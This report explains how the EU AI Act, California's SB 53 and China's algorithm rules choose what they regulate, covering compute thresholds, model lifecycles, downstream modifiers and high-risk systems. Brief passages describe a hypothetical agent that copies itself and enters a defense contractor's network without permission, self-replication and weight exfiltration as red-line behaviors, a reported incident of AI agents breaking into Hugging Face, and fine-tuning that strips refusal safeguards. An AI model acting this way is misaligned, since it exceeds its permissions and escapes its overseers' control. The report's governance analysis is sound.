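# How the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's algorithm rules decide what and whom they regulate

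## What a law can attach a duty to

The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and China's rules on algorithms and generative AI are among the first binding laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. They differ in strictness and, more basically, in what they regulate. The AI Act has separate rules for trained models, for the products that companies build from them, and for certain practices. SB 53 covers companies that train very large models. The Chinese rules cover services that providers offer to the public and the algorithms behind those services.

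The *regulated unit* is the thing or person that a law attaches a duty or a ban to. AI has unusually many possible regulated units, because many files, programs and companies come between training a model and anything the model does in the world.

### From the training run to the act

Suppose a pharmacy company wants a chatbot on its website that answers questions about medicines. It has no AI researchers, so it builds the chatbot on a model from a large AI developer. The chatbot tells a customer that twice the maximum dose of a painkiller is safe. The customer takes that dose and ends up in the hospital.

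The chain behind that answer starts with a training run. The developer feeds an enormous amount of text to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network gets something wrong. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Later training teaches the network to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The result is a file of numbers, the connection strengths, which are called *weights*. The *model* is the weights together with the design that determines how a computer applies them.

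*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. American law repeatedly uses the figure 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips would take about twelve days. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed 10^26 and cites a projection of over 200 such models by 2030.

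The pharmacy company hires a contractor to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further to change what it does. The contractor uses a few thousand old customer questions with pharmacists' answers. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training run cost. It can also undo earlier training, including the developer's work in teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some methods change the model's weights, while others leave them as they are and add an adapter, a small file of extra trained numbers.

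The contractor could instead have used *distillation*, which means collecting the large model's answers to many questions and training a smaller model to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The smaller "student" need not contain any of the "teacher's" weights, yet it gains much of the teacher's ability. This is a problem for any law that judges a model by the compute used to train it.

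A developer has less control over a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them and mostly cannot see what people do with them, and users can more easily remove safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

A model cannot chat with anybody on its own, so the pharmacy company adds a chat window, standing instructions on tone and topics, a searchable store of medicine leaflets and a filter that blocks certain answers. The result is an *AI system*. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, while GPT-5 is one of the models that have powered it. The line between the two is not always clear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory,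 standards and policy documents and found that definitions of "AI model" were sparse and often derived from definitions of "AI system." They count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained numbers that the system uses to produce its output. By that test, the contractor's adapter belongs to the model, while the standing instructions and the leaflets belong only to the system. The filter could belong to the model or only to the system, depending on whether somebody trained it or wrote it as a list of rules.

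The company then puts the system on its website under its own name, making it a public service. Each customer who opens the chat window gets a running copy, an *instance*, with its own separate conversation. Thousands of instances may run at once from the same weights. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each one its own identifier, because a user account or product name does not identify which copy did something.

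Identifying which AI acted may be unnecessary for a simple chatbot, but it matters more for agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection, consults two other companies' models along the way, and ends up on a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls, and it is hard to say who did it or even how many actors there were.

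The pharmacy case is simpler but has the same difficulty. The model may have learned something false about painkillers in the original training run, or fine-tuning may have weakened its caution. The standing instructions may have told it never to send a customer elsewhere, the leaflet may have been out of date, or the customer may have spent an hour coaxing the answer out of it. Each explanation points to a different link in the chain, and usually to a different company or person.

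Courts and regulators already have to choose among such links. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court that convicted the developers of an app, AlienChat, over obscene material. The court found them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the parts they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. This remedy applied to the service and presumably left any personal data the model's weights had absorbed in place.

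### Trigger, duty-bearer and the changed product

Every law that follows raises three questions: what feature or event brings it into play (its *trigger*), who must comply and answer for a breach (its *duty-bearer*), and when a changed model or system counts as a new one, so that duties start again.

Road law, which raises the same questions, attaches duties to several units at once. In Europe a car maker needs type approval for a design before selling it, and one approval covers every car of that type. Each car also has its own registration and periodic inspection. The driver needs a license, which stays valid when the driver changes cars. If the maker redesigns the brakes, the approval may need an extension, but no driver has to retake a test. Licensing drivers does not make type approval redundant, since a good driver cannot make up for bad brakes.

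*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes AI rules triggered by the model, by its use, and by the company developing it. Outside AI, American drug rules apply to particular products. Many American banking rules depend instead on the institution and its size, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, which does not normally happen to a pill that has already shipped.

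Training compute is the best-known model trigger and a practical one. A developer can measure it, and can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) sets out these advantages and the main weakness, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the gap between compute and capability with o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. It could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also list questions a law would have to settle before anyone could calculate a model's training compute, such as whether to count failed runs or the compute spent generating artificial training data.

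A clear threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist, reporting on expert workshops held in 2023, compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

Triggers based on use have the opposite problem, because so much counts as use. A 2025 Texas bill covered AI involved in employment decisions, among others. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They prefer a trigger based on the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They concede that this rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers if such models became common, which seems a serious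 concession because distillation is so cheap.

A law may apply because of a model's size, but a person or company has to carry out the duties, since a file of weights cannot write a safety plan or pay a fine. All three laws put their duties on people and organizations, not on the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will be enough once AI agents work unsupervised for long periods. They want the law to be able to sanction the agents too, through a new kind of corporation that AIs run and humans own. None of the three laws provides for such an entity, and the proposal depends on agents responding to legal incentives much as companies do.

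A law that attaches duties to a product also has to settle when a changed product counts as a new one. Suppose a chatbot was checked for safety last month, and this week the developer updates the model, the pharmacy company rewrites the standing instructions, and the contractor refreshes the fine-tuning. If every small change makes a new product, the paperwork never ends, but if hardly any change does, a company can have a harmless version assessed and then alter it bit by bit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having large developers report at regular intervals on everything they train, store or deploy, and report major decisions in between. The reporting duty would then not depend on where one model ends and the next begins, though somebody would still have to judge which decisions were major.

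### Red lines and their units

An *international red line* is an AI behavior or use that states would agree to prohibit outright. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Verifying that nobody has crossed a line requires knowing what to inspect, which depends on the regulated unit.

Proposed red lines for AI can apply to uses, behaviors or capabilities. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes uses that people must not make of AI, such as mass surveillance, from behaviors that a system must never show, such as helping with a biological weapon even when a user insists. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds capabilities. A ban on a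 use applies to whoever is using the system, while a ban on a behavior concerns what the system does in operation. A ban on a capability most naturally concerns the model itself. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate leans toward red lines on capabilities, under which developers would have to show before release that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

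*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats self-replication, in which an AI copies itself without human approval, as one of the easier red lines to define, easier than "power-seeking," because copying is an identifiable action. But if an agent copies itself to a rented server, what counts as a breach depends on what the ban applies to. If it applies to the model's weights, every product built on that model may be in breach, including a pharmacy chatbot with no access to any server. If it applies to the system, only the agent product is in breach, with the tools and permissions that made the copying possible. If it applies to the instance, only that run is in breach, and shutting down the run and its copy ends the breach while thousands of identical agents keep running. If the ban is a duty on the company to take certain precautions, there may have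 been no breach at all. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording and later disagree in good faith about whether anyone had violated it.

One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the abstract danger that prompted it. This is a fair objection to defining a forbidden act narrowly, but it has less force against naming the unit a duty attaches to, because that doesn't require a theory of power-seeking.

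### The three laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Regulation 2026/1744 amended it. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the expert report of the same name, gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

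California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Maldonado reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's compute threshold.

China regulates AI through separate sets of rules rather than a single act. They cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis," or AI-generated and AI-altered media (January 2023), and generative AI services (August 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, leads enforcement alongside other ministries.

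## The EU rules for general-purpose models and those who modify them

Chapter V of the AI Act regulates models directly, whatever products companies build from them. Its duties fall on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider has the same duties whether it is in San Francisco or Paris, and giving the model away does not by itself remove them. In the pharmacy example, the provider is the large AI developer. The pharmacy company did not develop the model, though it may have duties for its chatbot under the rules for AI systems.

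Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality," competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping, until the company places them on the market. It gives no number of tasks and no standard of competence, so a developer could be unsure whether its model qualifies.

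### The 10^23 test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission enforces the rules for these models and has announced that it will follow the guidelines when it does. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

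The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The Commission estimated the compute behind eight unnamed models of about the right size. One had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5×10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. Another had 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3×10^23. The test can therefore cover a model with fewer than the recital's billion parameters and exclude one with almost four billion.

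Training compute is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, and the definition takes precedence over it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does only one job, even though it generates text. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only compose songs or sharpen images. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. This exception will matter more as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

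Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. These duties mostly involve documenting and sharing information, and none requires the provider to make the model less dangerous.

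### Systemic risk above 10^25

That requirement applies only to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach or their effects on areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities," which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as equivalent. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, it notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation.

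Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The Commission counts a model copying out its own weights as a serious incident, so the EU already requires providers to report one of the behaviors proposed for an international red line.

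The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations or learning that the model will pass it. Large training runs are planned well ahead, so in practice the notification is often due before training starts. The provider's estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. The Commission also answers some of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about what to count. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer later discards, but not compute used for safety testing or for research experiments that only produce knowledge for the staff.

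The compute used to train the teacher model in distillation does not count toward the student model's total either. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one to imitate it using 5×10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the teacher's examples. The small model is at half the 10^25 FLOP threshold, however close its abilities are to the large model's. To classify it as a model with systemic risk, the Commission would have to show that it has high-impact capabilities, or designate it.

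A provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, and the extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot use its safeguards to support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep managing. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

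The Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve. The 10^25 threshold changes only if the Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which Article 51(3) requires it to do when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming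 test*, reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments made up to July 27, 2026, still gives 10^25. The lower figure, 10^23, is in the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can change it by amending them.

The number of models above each line is less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number above 10^23 at 324 or more in May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list, apparently last updated in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. Many of those estimates are rough, because developers often publish nothing about compute and Epoch has to infer it from test scores. Both counts must be far too low by now. Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26, ten times the EU's upper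 line, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Few people would call the 300th model on such a list one of the most advanced, so either the line will have to move or the Commission will have to consider many arguments from providers.

### One model, many versions

Any such count also depends on what is treated as one model. Developers usually keep changing a model after its first training run. They train it to follow instructions and to reason at greater length, compress it so that it costs less to run, and release it again under a new version number. The European Commission concedes that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it interprets the word "model" broadly. A model's *lifecycle* begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider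 does to the model afterwards, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

The EU rules therefore treat the versions developed from one pre-training run as a single model, even when further training changes the weights. Epoch AI counts models in much the same way. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Most users would have called them two models, since R1 could work through hard problems in a way that V3 could not.

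For models with systemic risk, this reading deals quite well with a company that has a harmless version assessed and then gradually alters it. The provider has to assess and reduce risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions, so passing one assessment is not enough. A model that starts below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can also cross it through later training, and the provider has to keep a running total of the compute used. For other general-purpose models, the provider mainly has to keep its documentation up to date.

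Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies the later deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. Under this reading, a company that released a model in June 2025 and has kept training it could apparently launch a much stronger version in December 2026 and still have eight months to comply. A competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply from the day of release.

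A developer can also merge the weights of two models into a third. The Commission then adds up the compute used for both, but it does not explain which model's lifecycle the merged model continues. It names distillation as one reason why boundaries between models are hard to draw, but does not settle whether a student model that shares none of its teacher's weights continues the teacher's lifecycle.

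### When a modifier becomes a provider

The lifecycle reading covers only the original provider and those acting for it. According to Recital 97, other people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when such a *downstream modifier* becomes a provider. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, with a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model.

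Suppose the original model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train. A company that modifies it would normally become a provider only if it used more than a third of that, 2×10^25 FLOP, for further training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about as much, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, to train GPT-4, once its flagship model.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took, because developers keep it secret. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) if it does not. In the example, the fallback is a sixth of the real threshold, so a modifier who spent 5×10^24 would count as a provider if the developer kept the figure secret, but only as a customer if the developer disclosed it. Modifiers of very large models therefore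 have a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, and its duties depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If the original model does not, the modifier has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

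The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model in ways that matter to regulators and to companies building on it, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk, so someone else should assess it. The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would treat the two modifiers differently. These are decent reasons for a fairly high relative threshold, but they do not explain why it should be a third rather than a tenth, and the Commission cites no measurements on that point. It admits that few modifications may meet the criterion now and calls it "primarily forward-looking."

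The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a much stricter version in April 2025, with fixed thresholds that the Commission dropped three months later.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test for a general-purpose model | Over 10^22 FLOP; generates text or images | Over 10^23 FLOP; generates language, or images or video from text |
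| Provider trains its own model further | New model above about 3×10^21 FLOP (ordinary duties) or 3×10^24 FLOP (systemic-risk duties) | Same model, whatever the compute |
| Someone else modifies a model | Ordinary duties above about 3×10^21 FLOP | Duties above a third of the original's compute |
| Someone else modifies a systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk duties above about 3×10^24 FLOP | Duties above a third of the original's compute |
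| Modification takes a smaller model past 10^25 FLOP in total | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |

The Commission said it raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 because the draft had relied on several models that universities and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, which did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The threshold for modifiers of the largest models rose much more. In the example above, the threshold for ordinary duties went from about 3×10^21 to 2×10^25, roughly 6,000 times higher.

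An example shows why the last row of the table matters. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk line, so it never has to assess systemic risk. Another company then trains the model further with 2.5×10^24 FLOP. The total, 1.05×10^25, is above the line, but the modifier has used slightly less than a third as much compute as the original training and does not normally become a provider. The AI Office had written its rule for this case because otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. Under the final guidelines, the Commission could still argue that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change, but it would have to do so case by case, and the modifier would have little reason to come forward.

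### How well the one-third rule works

A chain of modifiers can have a similar result. Suppose three companies work in turn on the model that took 6×10^25 FLOP, and each adds 1.5×10^25 to the version it received. None of them reaches the one-third threshold of 2×10^25, but together they add 4.5×10^25, three quarters of the original compute. If each company may treat the version it received as the "original," the threshold rises with every step. Three companies that each add just under a third could then bring the model to nearly 2.4 times its original compute without any of them becoming a new provider. The Commission does not explain how to count compute in such a chain. The scenario is unlikely at this scale because very few companies have that much compute to spare, but it is easier to imagine with a small open-weight model that hundreds of people pass around and improve.

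The rule also depends heavily on who modifies the model. If the original developer spends another 4×10^25 FLOP training its own model, it remains the same model, but if another company does identical training on the same weights, the result is a new model with a new provider, even if the two sets of final weights are identical. This distinction makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility than as a definition of a model, because the original developer already has continuing duties for whatever it does to its model, while the other company has none until the law creates them.

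It is not always obvious who modified a model. Many developers, for example, let customers fine-tune one over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission would decide case by case who the modifier is, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the pharmacy company's contractor fine-tuned the model this way, the Commission might well regard the developer as the modifier.

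A bigger weakness is that compute measures the amount of training, not its effect on the model. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters. By the 6 × P × D formula, 6×10^25 FLOP corresponds to 100 trillion tokens of training data. The contractor fine-tunes it on 5,000 questions and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens. This takes about 3×10^18 FLOP, nearly seven million times less than the one-third threshold. Because both calculations use the same number of parameters, the contractor would need a third as much data as the original developer to reach the threshold. That is about 33 trillion tokens, far more than any pharmacy has. Yet a few thousand examples can be enough to weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

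The AI Office's draft assumed that no downstream modification yet significantly changed systemic risk. This is hard to accept if safeguards help keep the risk down. The Commission does have a possible defense. It ignores safeguards when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, and removing them adds little to the model's capabilities. A competent developer should also foresee that people will try to remove safeguards and address this in its own risk assessment. On this view, the original provider is responsible for cheap tampering, and responsibility should pass to the modifier only for large and unforeseeable changes.

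That works reasonably well when a developer keeps its weights private, but less well when it releases them, because it can foresee the tampering but can't stop it. For models without systemic risk, it hardly works, since Chapter V doesn't require anyone to assess how dangerous they are.

The Commission has room to go further, because one third is only an indicator and the underlying test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous could meet that test. However, the Commission's question-and-answer page on the guidelines says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that relied on that sentence would have a fair complaint if the Commission later pursued it over a modification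 that used 3×10^18 FLOP. A better rule would probably test behavior before and after a change, at least for models with systemic risk. Reports by the Commission's research arm on regulating general-purpose models include work on how to account for behavioral changes, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Behavioral tests cost more than calculating compute, though, and a modifier would have to run them before knowing whether it had any duties.

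### Open source, closed markets and internal models

Providers of open-source models get a partial exemption. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption. The rationale is that openness already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide, which is plausible for a small model. This rationale does not address safety, so extending the exemption to the most capable models would make little sense.

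To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and the license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission excludes licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, as well as those that require a further license above a certain number of monthly users. The license may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider also must not charge for the model, though it may sell optional support. The Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Many models loosely called open source would fail one of these conditions.

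A developer outside the EU can avoid being a model's provider under the Act by excluding the EU market, including use of the model in products meant for the EU, "in a clear and unequivocal way." Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and launches the product in Europe. Normally the developer is still the model's provider, because the model has reached the EU market inside the product. If the developer has excluded the EU market, the software company becomes the provider instead.

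Without this rule, a line in a contract could leave a model on the EU market with no provider. But the rule puts a severe burden on the software company, which must document a model it did not train, summarize data it may never have seen, and evaluate the model if it has systemic risk. The company becomes a provider even if it changes none of the model's weights, while a company that retrains a model with a quarter of the original compute normally does not. The rule probably works as a deterrent, because a company that cannot meet the duties has to choose another model or stay out of the EU.

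It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. Recital 97 would also exempt models used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

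The lifecycle reading may settle some of these cases. If an internal research model comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission considers it a stage of the same model, so the provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers it. An internal model from a separate pre-training run would not be linked to the model on sale in this way.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

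Providers' duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, and those that show it another way can expect more questions.

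According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. If the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP reaches the hundreds, the unit will have several models per person to oversee.

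The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. On September 11 a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If "model" means every version the provider has made from one pre-training run, a recall could in principle cover all of them, including versions nobody has complained about, though the Commission could presumably also order something narrower. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can comply by switching it off for European customers, but a recall cannot remove open weights that people have already downloaded.

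## The EU rules for AI systems: provider, deployer and substantial modification

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The original rules treat an AI system much as EU law treats a toy or an elevator. The manufacturer checks the product against a list of requirements before selling it, keeps a file documenting the check, and remains responsible for the product afterwards.

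That approach works only if somebody knows what the product is for. An elevator carries people between floors, and its manufacturer can test whether it does so safely. A language model might write birthday poems in one product and reject job applicants in another. The rules for systems therefore depend on a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Training compute plays no part, so a system may or may not be high-risk whatever the size of the model it is built on.

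### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 defines high-risk systems using two lists. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the term "safety component." A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A feature that merely adds convenience or efficiency does not count, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if the manufacturer calls it a convenience.

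Annex III covers uses outside product-safety law in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. In employment, these include recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system that plans office social events is not high-risk, even if the human resources department runs it.

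Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if its task is minor, such as a narrow procedural step, preparatory work, or improving something a person has already finished. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A system that does *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, never qualifies, so a tool that ranks applicants would normally stay high-risk. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and a national authority can overrule the decision.

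A high-risk AI system does not stop being high-risk just because a person makes the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight changed their classification.

### What providers and deployers must do, and from when

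The provider of a high-risk system has most of the obligations. It must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may currently need an outside body for the assessment, so the vendor of a recruitment tool assesses its own product. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

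The *deployer* is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a non-personal activity, such as an employer that buys the recruitment tool. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control, and tell the provider about serious incidents. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. This split makes sense while the provider knows how the system works and the deployer uses it as intended. It is harder to apply when the deployer changes the system, because a deployer that becomes a provider takes on far more work.

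None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies had published one of the planned standards, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The rules on when a customer becomes a provider are in the same part of the Act, so the postponement covers them too.

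Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a further exemption. For example, a vendor that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies of the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules, until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, even though the software needs regular updates.

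### How a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system.

One way for a company to become a provider is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. For example, a retailer would become a provider if it bought a hiring tool and offered it to its franchisees under its own brand. The Act allows the retailer and the vendor to divide the duties differently by contract, an option it does not mention for the other two ways of becoming a provider.

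Another way to become the provider is to make a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. If the original provider makes such a modification, it stays the provider but has to assess the system again.

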